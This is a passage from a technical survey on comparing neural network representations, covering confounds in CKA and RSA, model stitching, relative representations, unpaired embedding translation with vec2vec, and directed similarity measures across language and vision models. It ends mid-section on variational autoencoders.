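Labels are one source of such agreement, and the raw inputs are another. Two photographs with similar pixels tend to have similar representations in the early layers of almost any network. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, by Cui, Kumar and colleagues, corrects for this with a regression. Let K be a network's table of similarities between inputs and K₀ the same table for the raw pixels. The corrected table is

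K − αK₀, with α = ΣKᵢⱼK₀ᵢⱼ / ΣK₀ᵢⱼ².

This choice of α makes the remaining entries as small as possible. After correcting both networks' tables, one removes any negative eigenvalues to make the tables valid inputs for CKA, then compares them as usual.

Cui and colleagues made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. On 20 images, CKA between the random networks' first layers was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. After the correction, the related pair scored higher, as expected, with 0.72 against 0.43 for the random pair. Chance may also have inflated the original scores, because 20 images is a very small sample.

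A larger test compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA distinguished all 50 pairs from pairs of random networks. Ordinary CKA distinguished none or 28%, depending on how the researchers made the random networks. From the fifth block on, neither version distinguished more than 4%. The deeper layers may really differ, since the two datasets contain different classes. But the correction also assumes that pixel similarity has a linear, additive effect, which is less plausible in deeper layers.

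The correction made a large difference for a language model fine-tuned on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. Representations should change more when the new data are less like the original data. The rank correlation between the change in representations and the difference in data was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version. For predicting accuracy on corrupted images, however, the correction raised the rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

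Removing pixel similarity might not help in the label example, because images of the same class may not have similar pixels. One would instead replace K₀ with a table that has a 1 for each pair of images in the same class and a 0 for every other pair.

### A few dominant inputs

Sometimes a small minority of the inputs decides the score. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, compared all pairs of layers within single image networks. In very wide or deep networks, CKA was close to 1 across long runs of consecutive layers, which appeared as bright blocks on a heat map. The reason lies in another way of writing linear CKA:

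CKA = ΣᵢΣⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σλᵢ² Σμⱼ²).

Here uᵢ and vⱼ are the two layers' principal components, each a unit vector with one entry per input, and λᵢ and μⱼ are their variances. If the first component accounts for nearly all the variance in each layer, CKA is approximately (u₁·v₁)². Layers within a block had such a component, and each layer passed it to the next.

The same researchers traced that component to particular images in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022). Some images' values on the first component were orders of magnitude above the median. In one training run of a 164-layer network, these dominant images had blue backgrounds, and in another they had white ones. Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images removed the blocks in all three runs, and leaving out 1% was enough in one of them. Solid-colour images, made by repeating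 the top-left pixel of a dominant image, activated the layers even more strongly. This is good evidence that simple properties of a few images caused the blocks.

Dominant inputs can also hide similarity. Suppose two networks each have 50 independent variables with a variance of 1, and each network adds 100 to its first variable for 1% of the inputs. If the 1% is the same in both networks and everything else is unrelated, linear CKA is 0.98. If everything else is identical but each network has a different 1%, CKA is 0.005. With 10,000 inputs and k = 10, mKNN would be much closer to the truth, at about 0.002 in the first case and 0.97 in the second. Each run had its own dominant images, which may explain why layers inside the blocks looked so different across random seeds.

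A single high-variance variable can also determine the score, as in the earlier example of two networks that share only one variable. In language models, one variable may have far more variance than the others. If that variable mainly marks the first token of each text, for example, the score depends largely on whether the researcher includes first tokens. A comparison is therefore worth repeating without the inputs and variables that contribute most to the variance.

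### Features that coincide in the test images

Two networks may also respond to different features that happen to occur together in the test images. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) constructed an example in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one image network on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and another on the same photographs with one added pixel, whose position indicated the class. The second network classified images perfectly with the pixel and was near chance without it, so it had learned to rely on the pixel.

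The researchers had placed the pixels so that classes far apart in the first network also had pixels far apart. On images with the pixel, RSA between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained networks, but it was low on images without the pixel. RSA was also much lower when the pixel positions did not match the first network's arrangement of classes, even though the pixel still indicated the class.

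In a similar experiment, a network that relied on a small patch matched recordings from macaque visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did. Another experiment used a less contrived arrangement, in which related categories, such as human faces and human bodies, had pixels near each other. This was enough to make the network as similar to human brain recordings as a normal network was. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show whether such confounds explain published findings. But the last experiment suggests that a confound need not copy a network's geometry in detail, because many features of natural images follow the same hierarchy of categories.

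Inputs can also mislead RSA and CKA in the other direction. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers four neurons that respond to a direction on a circle. Their preferred directions are 90° apart, and each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and its preferred direction, or 0 if the cosine is negative. A linear readout can still recover the input exactly after all four preferred directions are rotated by an angle φ, so two such networks with different values of φ determine each other.

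Yet their similarity tables differ. For inputs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the dot product between the representations of neighbouring directions is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0° and 0.5 when φ is 45°. Linear CKA between these two cases is 0.82 instead of 1. The angle φ can also drift during training, so a network's similarity table may change even though the network still encodes the same information.

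### Inputs that come in time order

Permutation tests assume that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning that if X and Y are unrelated, pairing their rows differently does not change their joint distribution. Recordings over time violate this because each moment resembles the next. Two unrelated signals that both drift slowly will often appear to move together. Shuffling the rows freely removes the drift, so the shuffled scores are too low and the observed score looks significant when it is not.

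The effect can be large. Suppose 1,080 consecutive windows of a recording contain only as much independent variation as 100 separate inputs, and both representations have an effective dimension of 20. By the earlier approximation, the chance baseline of CKA is about 20/120, or 0.17, whereas freely shuffling the windows would give an estimate of about 20/1,100, or 0.02.

Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, faced this problem in electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Six people watched three hours of a television series, and the researchers compared 14 EEG models with one another and with models of the video and its captions. They shifted one model's whole sequence by some number of windows, moving the windows pushed past the end back to the start, instead of shuffling freely. This breaks the pairing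 but keeps nearly all of each sequence's smoothness. With 1,080 windows there are only 1,079 possible shifts, so researchers can try them all, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,080.

Similarity between EEG models from different families exceeded the shifted baseline at the 5% level in all 78 comparisons by mKNN and 75 of 78 by CKA. The shifted baseline mattered more in comparisons with video models. Neighbour overlap between one family of EEG models and the image model DINOv2 rose with the size of the EEG model, but the shifted baseline rose by a similar amount. With a freely shuffled baseline, the rise in overlap could have looked like convergence with scale.

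Circular shifts assume that the recording's statistical properties stay roughly the same throughout. If participants grow tired over three hours, the beginning and end are not interchangeable. A shift of only one or two windows also leaves similar moments paired, which makes the test somewhat conservative. Two EEG models that both track something simple, such as overall signal strength, would still pass because they receive the same recordings. Ruling that out would require conditioning on signal strength, as with the class label.

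### Determination under a change of inputs

Information-theoretic tests have the same problems, because entropy and mutual information are also averages over the chosen inputs. Suppose network 1 has a variable X for the shape of a fruit, long or round, and network 2 has a variable Y for its colour, yellow or red. In a dataset with equal numbers of bananas and strawberries, each variable determines the other. In a dataset where all four combinations of shape and colour are equally common, H(Y|X) is 1 bit and mutual information is 0, although neither network has changed. A sample can also easily miss rare exceptions. If one fruit in a thousand breaks the pattern, a sample of 1,000 contains no exception about 37% of the time.

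Exact determination does carry over to any selection from the inputs that established it, because the same function f still works. Approximate determination carries over less well. If a new distribution makes no input more than c times as likely as before, then for discrete variables

H_new(Y|X) ≤ c × H_old(Y|X),

because the average surprise of the old predictor can rise by at most a factor of c. For a class with a tenth of the inputs, c is 10. An overall H(Y|X) of 0.05 bits therefore guarantees only that it is at most 0.5 bits within that class. For inputs that the old distribution never produced, there is no guarantee at all.

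Mutual information would not have revealed the added pixel either. On images with the pixel, both networks encoded the class fairly reliably, so they shared roughly 3 bits or more wherever the pixels were, whereas the RSA score fell when the arrangement of classes differed. Unlike this similarity, which depends on the added pixel, the trivial determination between language models discussed earlier holds for every prompt.

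### Inputs that could break the match

Testing a fitted map on new inputs is a standard precaution, but it is not enough if the new inputs have the same classes or feature correlations as the original ones. In the label example, a linear regression from X to Y would explain about 82% of the variance on new images from the same 10 classes, but none of the variance within any one class. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) recommends testing on held-out categories and on controlled stimuli that separate features that usually occur together.

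Repeating a comparison on several datasets shows how much the score depends on the choice of dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) computed CKA between pairs of 64 vision models on 23 datasets, then checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. This pattern was more consistent for self-supervised models, which learn without labels, than for image classifiers or models trained on images with text. Pairs with middling average similarity varied most across datasets, so a middling score from one dataset is especially unreliable.

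A more demanding check is to look for inputs on which the networks disagree. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) started from noise and adjusted an image step by step until two networks classified it differently. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to distances between representations instead of outputs. It used six networks with the same architecture but different training. Computer-generated faces were adjusted so that each network's distances were easy to predict from a second copy with another random seed but hard to predict from the other five networks. The second copy kept the procedure from exploiting quirks of a single seed.

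They then asked 90 people to judge how different the two faces in each pair looked, with 30 people for each of three sets of faces. On random faces, and on faces chosen to cover a wide range of differences, no network predicted the judgments significantly better than all the others. One network did predict them significantly better on the optimised faces, and a second optimised set gave the same result. That network had learned to recover the settings of the face generator that produced the stimuli, which may have favoured it. Still, the experiment shows that differences between networks can go undetected on ordinary inputs.

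To test determination, one can similarly search for a pair of inputs that would refute it, almost identical in network 1 but far apart in network 2. Failing to find such a pair is only weak evidence of determination. The inputs should also stay realistic, because otherwise the search may only find strange images on which almost any two networks would differ. Golan and colleagues kept their images realistic by adjusting the settings of a face generator instead of individual pixels.

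## Joining networks: what model stitching and translation between models show

In model stitching, a researcher connects two networks and checks whether the combination works, instead of searching for inputs on which they disagree. Translation methods learn a map from one model's representations to another's.

### How stitching works

1. Take two trained networks and freeze all their weights.
2. Cut each network at a chosen layer. Keep the early layers of one network, the sender, and the late layers of the other, the receiver.
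3. Put a small trainable map between the two halves. It is usually affine, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant.
4. Train only this map, so that the joined network does the task as well as possible.
5. Measure the joined network's performance on new inputs and compare it with the receiver's original performance.

Let X be the sender's activations, S the map and h the receiver's late layers, so that the joined network computes h(S(X)). Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, define the stitching penalty as

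penalty = lowest error of h(S(X)) over all allowed S − error of the original receiver.

A penalty of 3 percentage points means that swapping in the sender's early layers lowers the receiver's accuracy by 3 points. A negative penalty means that the swap raises it.

In an image network, a layer holds a list of variables for each position in the image. The usual map applies the same matrix at every position, so it can mix the variables at one position but cannot move information between positions.

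### Early results

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 to study when two image networks' representations are equivalent. Their stitched networks were often nearly as accurate as the originals. Some early layers worked even in a network trained for a different task, as when layers from a network trained to recognise places were stitched into AlexNet, which classifies objects.

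Bansal and colleagues used model stitching to test whether successful networks learn similar representations. They trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in random seed, using several architectures. Joining a pair raised the error by at most about 3 points, wherever they made the join. On ImageNet, joining self-supervised networks to a supervised one raised the error by at most 5 points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, the largest increase was 3 points, although CKA between the two networks varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers.

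Stitching layers trained on 25,000 images into a network trained on 10,000 raised its accuracy, and layers from a wider network improved a narrower one. Bansal and colleagues see this as evidence that better networks learn better versions of the same representations.

*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of fitting the map S. Task-loss matching trains S to make the joined network's outputs correct or match the receiver's usual outputs. Direct matching uses least squares to make S(X) as close as possible to the receiver's own activations Y on the same inputs, without using the outputs.

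With task-loss matching, pairs of ResNet-20 networks kept nearly all of the receiver's accuracy at most layers, and 80% in the worst case, after the first layer. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others.

The two criteria can also conflict. When Csiszárik and colleagues trained the least-squares map further on the task, performance improved but CKA between S(X) and Y fell. When they stitched a network to itself and trained the map to lower CKA while preserving accuracy, CKA dropped below 0.7 and accuracy hardly changed.

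### What a successful stitch implies

If the joined network is accurate, a map of the allowed kind can turn X into input that the receiver's late layers can use to do the task. Stitching measures the V-information that X has about the task, where each predictor in V is an affine map followed by the receiver's late layers. X therefore approximately determines the correct answer, but it may not determine Y.

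In the three-bit example, each bit is coded as −1 or 1, the sender holds X = (A, B), the receiver holds Y = (A, C), and the task is to report A. Mapping (a, b) to (a, 0) gives the receiver A, so the joined network is always right. The same is true with the networks swapped, so stitching succeeds perfectly in both directions even though neither representation determines the other. Direct matching would detect this, because the best map from X to Y recovers A but not C and so explains only half the variance.

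Stitching just before the final layer is even less informative about the receiver. Suppose all that remains of the receiver is a linear classifier for 10 classes, with 10 linearly independent weight vectors. A suitable S can turn this classifier into any other linear classifier for 10 classes. The result then depends only on how well a linear classifier can read the label from X, so any such receiver would give the same result.

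A failed stitch is also hard to interpret. Csiszárik and colleagues treat the measured performance as a lower bound, because training can get stuck on a poor map. Starting training from the least-squares map was more reliable than starting from random values. Klabunde and colleagues also list the randomness of training as a source of unstable results.

### Networks that rely on different cues

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together networks they had trained to use different information. Their images showed handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The receiver learned to recognise digits while the colours varied at random, and one sender learned to recognise colours while the digits varied at random. They then trained the map on images in which colour and digit both indicated the class. At every layer tested, the joined network was more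 accurate than the receiver alone.

The sender might have passed on information about shape that it did not use. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain patches of colour and stitched it into a receiver trained on grey digits. They trained and tested the map only on colour patches. The joined network got 100% of the patches right, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on digits. The inputs contained no information about digits, so none could have reached the receiver.

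They also replaced the sender with random noise. For each class they drew one random vector, then used thousands of noisy copies of it as activations. The table shows the results of this test on a network trained on ImageNet, along with two tests that used real senders. Each column gives the accuracy, in percent, for one point where the sender's activations entered the receiver.

| Sender and receiver | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final classifier | Receiver on its own task |
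|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise clusters into ImageNet | 5 | 4 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) into birdsong | 15 | 19 | 25 | 46 | 76 | 88 | 78 |
| Stylised ImageNet into ImageNet | 11 | 11 | 18 | 30 | 45 | 49 | 76 |

The birdsong network had learned to identify species from pictures of sound recordings. With a trained map in front of its final classifier, it sorted photographs into 10 classes more accurately than it had identified bird species. Some stitches fail, as in the last row. The sending network there was trained on images with altered textures, which forced it to rely on shape, but it was also a weaker classifier before stitching.

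In another test, Smith and colleagues cut a digit network in two, rejoined it with a trainable map, and shifted every label by one, so that a 7 was labeled 8. The joined network learned the new labels, especially when the cut was in a later layer. So when the input was a 7, the map must have produced activations that the receiver classified as an 8. This is strong evidence that good performance does not require S(X) to resemble Y.

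Smith and colleagues think these stitches succeed mainly because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters, which the map can assign to the receiver's classes. When they added more noise around each cluster, accuracy fell. In most of these tests, the researchers departed from normal practice by training the map on a task that the receiver had never learned. However, the first test with coloured digits, which followed the usual procedure, was misleading in the same way.

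The noise clusters also provide a baseline, since they contain only the label. In the ImageNet network they stitched successfully from the third block onwards, so a successful stitch that late may reflect only a shared label. Bansal and colleagues used an untrained sender as a baseline, and its early layers fitted a trained receiver with a low penalty, while its late layers did badly. A successful stitch is therefore most informative in layers where both baselines fail, and some networks may have few such layers.

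### Activations unlike the receiver's own

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that late layers of small image networks could feed much earlier layers of other networks, and the combined networks were still highly accurate. They suspected that the map connecting the layers produced activations different from those the receiving network normally gets, but which led to similar outputs.

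In *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity tested this idea on ResNet-18 networks and small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They first checked whether each method rated a layer as most similar to itself, and then whether it could match the layer to the one in the same position in a network with a different seed.

| Method | ResNet, same network | ResNet, other seed | Transformer, same network | Transformer, other seed |
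|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 64% | 35% | 24% | 10% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 66% | 100% | 12% |
| Direct matching, scored by fit | 100% | 93% | 100% | 25% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 96% | 100% | 35% |

Random guessing would identify the correct layer 12.5% of the time for the ResNets and 8.3% for the transformers. Task-loss matching often scored a different layer as a better match for a given layer than that layer itself. For example, the output of a ResNet's eighth and last block could replace the output of any earlier block with essentially no loss of accuracy. The network has separated the classes by the last block, so the map only has to produce a pattern for each class that the receiver classifies correctly.

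Balogh and Jelasity then trained a detector for each layer to distinguish the receiver's normal activations from unusual ones. When the last block fed the layers after the first block, the detector could perfectly separate the stitched activations from normal ones. Even when they stitched a layer to itself and started from a map that changed nothing, training sometimes moved the activations far enough for the detector to distinguish them from normal ones. When direct matching performed well, the activations it gave the receiver mostly looked normal.

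This is good evidence that task-loss matching exploits how the receiver behaves on activations it never normally produces. It also explains why CKA could fall while accuracy rose in Csiszárik and colleagues' experiment. Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching instead, although their evidence comes only from image classifiers.

### Replies and further controls

Defenders of stitching had anticipated that the map might learn too much of the task itself, and Bansal and colleagues kept it linear for this reason. When they let it combine neighbouring positions, in windows of up to nine by nine, the error hardly changed. Csiszárik and colleagues found that in later layers, direct matching did as well with only rotations as with an unrestricted linear map. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes stitching from a random network to measure how much unwanted learning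 the map does, and proves that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can bound the error after stitching.

These controls limit how much the map can compute but do not show which cues the sender uses, since even a linear map can match clusters that encode only a label. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, address this by finding image differences that barely change the sender's activations. They adjust random noise until the sender's activations are almost the same as for a real image. They then train the map on the resulting images, with the receiver's own response to each one as the target, and test the joined network on real images.

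If the receiver also treats each altered image like the original, the map learns the right relation. If not, the map learns targets that are wrong for real images, and the joined network performs badly. Each altered image, paired with its original, is a possible counterexample to the claim that X determines Y, because X is nearly the same for both and Y may differ.

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched several senders into one CIFAR-10 network, including one that had learned to rely on a coloured pixel indicating the class. Ordinary stitching gave even this sender a high similarity score in deep layers, whether the map was trained to match the receiver's outputs or its activations. With the altered images, the pixel network's similarity soon fell to chance. Similarity fell less for a self-supervised network, and less still for one that differed from the receiver only in its seed.

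Direct matching had another weakness. When the researchers added pixels that predicted the class but that neither network had seen in training, all the ordinary methods used them to some extent. Direct matching can do this because the class predicts much of the receiver's activations. Using the altered images greatly reduced the effect.

The altered images are not natural, however, and two networks might disagree on them while agreeing on every real photograph. A low score therefore shows that one network's variables do not determine the other's over a wider set of inputs than most researchers have in mind. Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of functional similarity to check their method against.

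### Why a map that works on new inputs is direct evidence

Direct matching can test whether X determines Y. One fits S on some inputs, freezes it, and measures how well S(X) predicts Y on other inputs. If the predictions are accurate, Y is approximately S(X), where S is a known function.

This avoids the triviality objection. An affine map between two layers of 512 variables has only 262,656 parameters. It generally cannot recover the input and run the other network on it, and it cannot have stored the answers for inputs it was not fitted on. If it succeeds on those inputs, Y is a simple function of X on inputs of that kind. High mutual information would not show how complicated the function is.

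The errors also indicate how much information X contains about Y. Suppose the map explains 99% of the variance in one of network 2's variables on new inputs. The typical error is then a tenth of that variable's standard deviation. If the variable is Gaussian, X contains at least ½ log₂ 100 ≈ 3.3 bits of information about it. Testing whether X and Y determine each other requires a second map, from Y to X.

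The new inputs also have to differ from the old ones in the right ways. In the earlier example of two networks that shared only a class label, a linear map did well on new images only because those images came from the same classes as the old ones.

A good average fit can also miss variables that matter. When Csiszárik and colleagues limited maps to 4, 8 or 16 dimensions, those trained on the task did better than those chosen to preserve the most variance. Feeding S(X) to the receiver as well would therefore show whether the remaining errors affect its output. Balogh and Jelasity found that this combined test responded well to damage. They removed components from a layer and measured how much accuracy a linear classifier lost. The rank correlation between this loss and the direct matching score was 0.86 to 0.92 across six settings, compared with 0.63 to 0.90 for CKA.

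The part of a representation that the map misses may also be specific to its network. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, trained five networks on digits until their final representations had nearly the same simple geometry. The best rotation between each pair still left reconstruction errors of about 13%. When the researchers moved one network's classifier into another's coordinates, they could still identify its source from its behavior in all 20 ordered pairs. Because they allowed only rotations, some of these differences could be stretches that a general linear map would remove.

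### Relative representations

Fitting a map usually requires representations of the same inputs from both networks. Relative representations, which Luca Moschella, Valentino Maiorca and colleagues proposed in 2022, need only a small shared set called anchors. One replaces the representation E(z) of an input z with its similarities to the representations of the anchors a₁, …, aₖ:

r(z) = (cos(E(z), E(a₁)), …, cos(E(z), E(aₖ))),

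where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Rotating or uniformly scaling all of a network's representations leaves these angles unchanged. If two networks differ only in that way, their relative representations are identical, and late layers trained on one network's can use the other's without any further training. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, applies this kind of stitching to image reconstruction, to text and image classification, and to reinforcement learning.

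The method depends on the assumption about angles. Suppose an input lies at 20° in a two-dimensional representation, with anchors at 0° and 90°. Its relative representation is (0.94, 0.34), and rotating everything by 50° does not change it. Multiplying the second coordinate by 3 keeps the anchors' directions the same but moves the input to about 48°, which gives (0.68, 0.74). Each version is still a linear function of the other. A failure with relative representations may therefore mean only that the networks stretch space differently. Maiorca also covers methods that use paired examples to fit a direct translation from one space to the other.

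### Translation without paired data

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for anchors when translating between text embedding models, which turn a passage into a single vector. Its method, vec2vec, takes a set of vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages, and learns to translate vectors between the models.

This is possible if the two sets of vectors have similar shapes. If one cloud of vectors is a rotated copy of the other and has no symmetries, only one rotation aligns them. A perfectly round cloud would fit equally well in every orientation, so no method could find the right one.

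vec2vec uses small neural networks to carry each model's vectors into a shared space and out again. It trains them towards four goals:

- Translated vectors should be indistinguishable from the target model's real vectors, according to a second set of networks trained to tell them apart. The same applies to the two models' vectors in the shared space.
- Translating a vector to the other model and back should return the original.
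- Carrying a vector into the shared space and back to its own model should also return the original.
- Dot products between passages should stay the same after translation.

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages per model, taken from questions and their Wikipedia-based answers. They tested each translator by translating a passage's vector and checking whether the nearest of the target model's vectors belonged to the same passage. The first three rows of the table cover the 14 ordered pairs of models with different base networks. The last two rows involve CLIP, a model trained on images and text.

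| Test | Candidate passages | Correct passage nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of text as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Text model into CLIP | 8,192 | 0–35% |
| CLIP into text model | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The table leaves out pairs built on the same base network. Their vectors already matched without translation at least 99% of the time on the first kind of text, so these pairs cannot show that vec2vec learned anything.

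Picking the right passage from 8,192 requires 13 bits of information, and the translator was trained without being given matched pairs of vectors, so the best results are strong evidence of shared structure. The results on medical records show that a translation learned on one kind of text may not carry over to another, though even on those records the correct passage usually ranked far better than chance.

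Jha and colleagues also report the average cosine similarity between translated and true vectors, which was 0.74 to 0.87 on the first kind of text. But a simpler matching method reached 0.67 to 0.85 on the same pairs while almost never finding the right passage, probably because all of a model's vectors have a large component in common. A similarity of 0.80 also leaves 36% of the translated vector's squared length perpendicular to the true vector. vec2vec can therefore identify a passage without recovering its vector exactly, which is weaker than determining the whole representation.

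Training is fragile. Jha and colleagues ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best run. Removing any one of three main parts of the training objective reduced the share of correct matches to zero. For one pair of models, cutting one model's training vectors from a million to 50,000 lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, and cutting them to 10,000 lowered it to 1%.

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) repeated the main experiment on the same models with a much simpler method. It groups each model's vectors into clusters, then matches clusters between models by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others in its own model. Matching them once was unreliable, so Dar repeats this step several times and combines the results. The matched clusters serve as anchors for relative representations, which provide approximate pairs of passages. The method fits a rotation to these pairs,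 then improves the map by repeatedly matching neighbours and refitting.

The simpler method matched or exceeded vec2vec's accuracy with about 60,000 vectors instead of 2 million, and ran on an ordinary processor. Its final map is linear and close to a rotation. This is better evidence of a simple relation between the models than vec2vec's success, because vec2vec's translators are nonlinear and could have learned a more complicated one. Both experiments used finished text embeddings, in which distances are meant to reflect meaning, so they are weak evidence about the intermediate layers of other networks.

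## What directed and unit-level comparisons find in trained networks

The vec2vec experiments used final text embeddings. Agreement between the inner layers of ordinary language models would be better evidence of what networks share. Acevedo and colleagues compared such layers using Information Imbalance, a measure where 0 means perfect prediction and 1 means none. Most of their measurements involved DeepSeek-V3, an open language model with 671 billion parameters.

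### A large language model and a small one

One study ran DeepSeek-V3 and Llama3-8b on the same English sentences and compared layers at the same relative depth. It represented each sentence by averaging the activations at its last 20 tokens. Up to about the middle of the networks, each model's representations predicted the other's about equally well. In the second half, DeepSeek-V3's representations predicted Llama3-8b's far better than the reverse.

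The asymmetry concerns which sentences end up close together. It does not show that DeepSeek-V3's variables determine Llama3-8b's but not the reverse. Both models probably give no two of these sentences the same representation, so each determines the other in the trivial sense discussed earlier. The asymmetry could arise if, for example, a few high-variance directions decide the nearest neighbours in Llama3-8b's late layers.

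Acevedo and colleagues also compared English sentences with their translations, using pairs from novels in six other languages. Predictability was highest in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3 for all six, though lower for Hungarian than for the rest. Neither language predicted the other better in the central layers, but in the last quarter of the network, English predicted the other languages better than they predicted English. Averages over many tokens gave much better predictions than the last token alone.

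After the researchers shuffled the pairs, Information Imbalance was 1 in every layer. As with class labels, shuffling freely across novels cannot show how detailed the shared structure is. Sentences from the same novel share characters, setting and style, so some of the agreement may only reflect which novel a sentence came from. Shuffling within each novel would test this.

A lower Information Imbalance in one direction is weak evidence about which representation determines the other. When Acevedo and colleagues compared layers at different depths, late layers tended to predict earlier ones better than the reverse, even though only the early layers are certain to determine the late ones.

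### Photographs and captions

Which layers have the most predictable content depends on how a model was trained. Acevedo and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of different photographs of the same kind of object and ran both photographs in each pair through the same model. For DinoV2, which learns to give altered versions of an image similar representations, Information Imbalance fell steadily to about 0.35 at the last layer. For image-gpt, which predicts an image piece by piece as a language model predicts text, Information Imbalance was lowest about 42% of the way through, at 0.65, and rose to 0.85 by the end.

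They then compared photographs with captions, joining five captions by different people into one text for each photograph. DeepSeek-V3's representations of the captions predicted DinoV2's representations of the photographs with an Information Imbalance of 0.10, compared with 0.30 in the other direction. With image-gpt in place of DinoV2, the values were 0.40 and 0.60.

A value of 0.10 means that if two captions are nearest neighbours, one caption's photograph is, on average, among the nearest 5% to the other's. That is impressive agreement for two models trained separately on different kinds of data, but a rough sorting into beaches, dogs and football matches could produce much of it. The two hypothetical networks that shared only a label with 10 classes also scored 0.10.

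CLIP, whose text and image encoders were trained together, did worse, at about 0.25, partly because it accepts at most 77 tokens, which cut off the end of many captions. On captions short enough to fit, CLIP scored 0.18 and the separately trained pair 0.11. DeepSeek-V3 is also more than 5,000 times as large as CLIP's text encoder, but size alone does not explain the results, because image-gpt was the largest image model and aligned worst. Among three sizes of DinoV2, the smallest scored 0.15 and the other two 0.10.

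### Noise and the amount of training data

These models differ in size, training data and objective, so it is hard to tell what causes their agreement. Umar and Laio varied one factor at a time in a model simple enough to solve. Each input x has d independent Gaussian components, and its label is w·x plus noise, where w is a fixed list of weights. Two identical linear networks, each with one hidden layer, train on their own sets of n examples. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the weights in w divided by the variance of the noise, and α is n/d.

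If n is larger than d, each network recovers w plus an error that comes from the noise in its own examples. The variance of this error is the noise variance divided by α − 1, and the two networks' errors are independent. The correlation between what they learn is therefore

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)).

If n is smaller than d, the result is

ρ = α × SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)).

The extra factor α appears because n examples reveal only n of the d directions in w, and the two training sets reveal different ones.

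With an SNR of 5 and twice as many examples as input components, ρ is 5/(5 + 1), or 0.83, and the Conditional Copula Entropy (CCE), Umar and Laio's measure of alignment, is 0.25 nats. With only 10% more examples than components, ρ drops to 0.33 and CCE to 0.003 nats. When the number of examples n equals the number of components d, the network can only just fit its training examples. At this interpolation threshold, the error grows without limit and the correlation falls to 0. Since ρ is also near 0 for very small n, alignment first rises with the amount of data, falls to 0 at the threshold, then rises again.

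The triviality objection does not apply here because the analysis covers networks that start from small weights. In these networks, the hidden layer ends up carrying a single variable, however wide it is, and one variable cannot identify an input with 200 components. A ρ of 0.83 therefore means that neither network's variable determines the other's. A linear prediction of one from the other leaves 31% of the variance unexplained.

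The derivation assumes that both training sets vary along the same principal directions and that the first layer has this simple structure. Simulations with 200 input components and 100 hidden units matched the formula, which supports both assumptions. Networks with ReLU units followed the same pattern, except that some alignment remained at the threshold. Image classifiers trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with wrong labels serving as the noise, also followed the pattern. Those classifiers started from the same initial weights, which may have made them more alike than independently trained ones.

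Umar and Laio conclude that alignment does not track generalization, meaning performance on new data. When n is larger than d, linear networks trained at different SNRs have the same test error but different alignment. This mismatch arises partly because the error is measured in absolute terms. In this regime the test error, excluding noise in the test labels, depends only on the noise variance, so a stronger signal does not change it. Dividing this error by the signal variance gives a relative error of 1/(SNR × (α − 1)), and ρ equals 1/(1 + relative error). Alignment therefore rises as relative error falls when n is larger than d.

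Their comparison of a linear and a ReLU network trained on the same data is better evidence. The linear network had the lower test error at almost every sample size, as expected for a linear task. But the ReLU network's hidden layer predicted the linear network's hidden layer better than vice versa, probably because the linear network keeps little information beyond its output.

*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) adds to earlier evidence that equally accurate networks can have different representations. It compared 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then received the same further training. Average accuracy reached 98.6% for one history and 98.5% for the other, but the two networks in a pair still had measurably different representations and disagreed on 2.7% of predictions.

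### Whole latent spaces and single dimensions

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) allow a cleaner test of shared information because their built-in noise can hide differences between images. Murphy and colleagues compared VAEs that represented each image with 10 latent dimensions and differed only in their random starting point.

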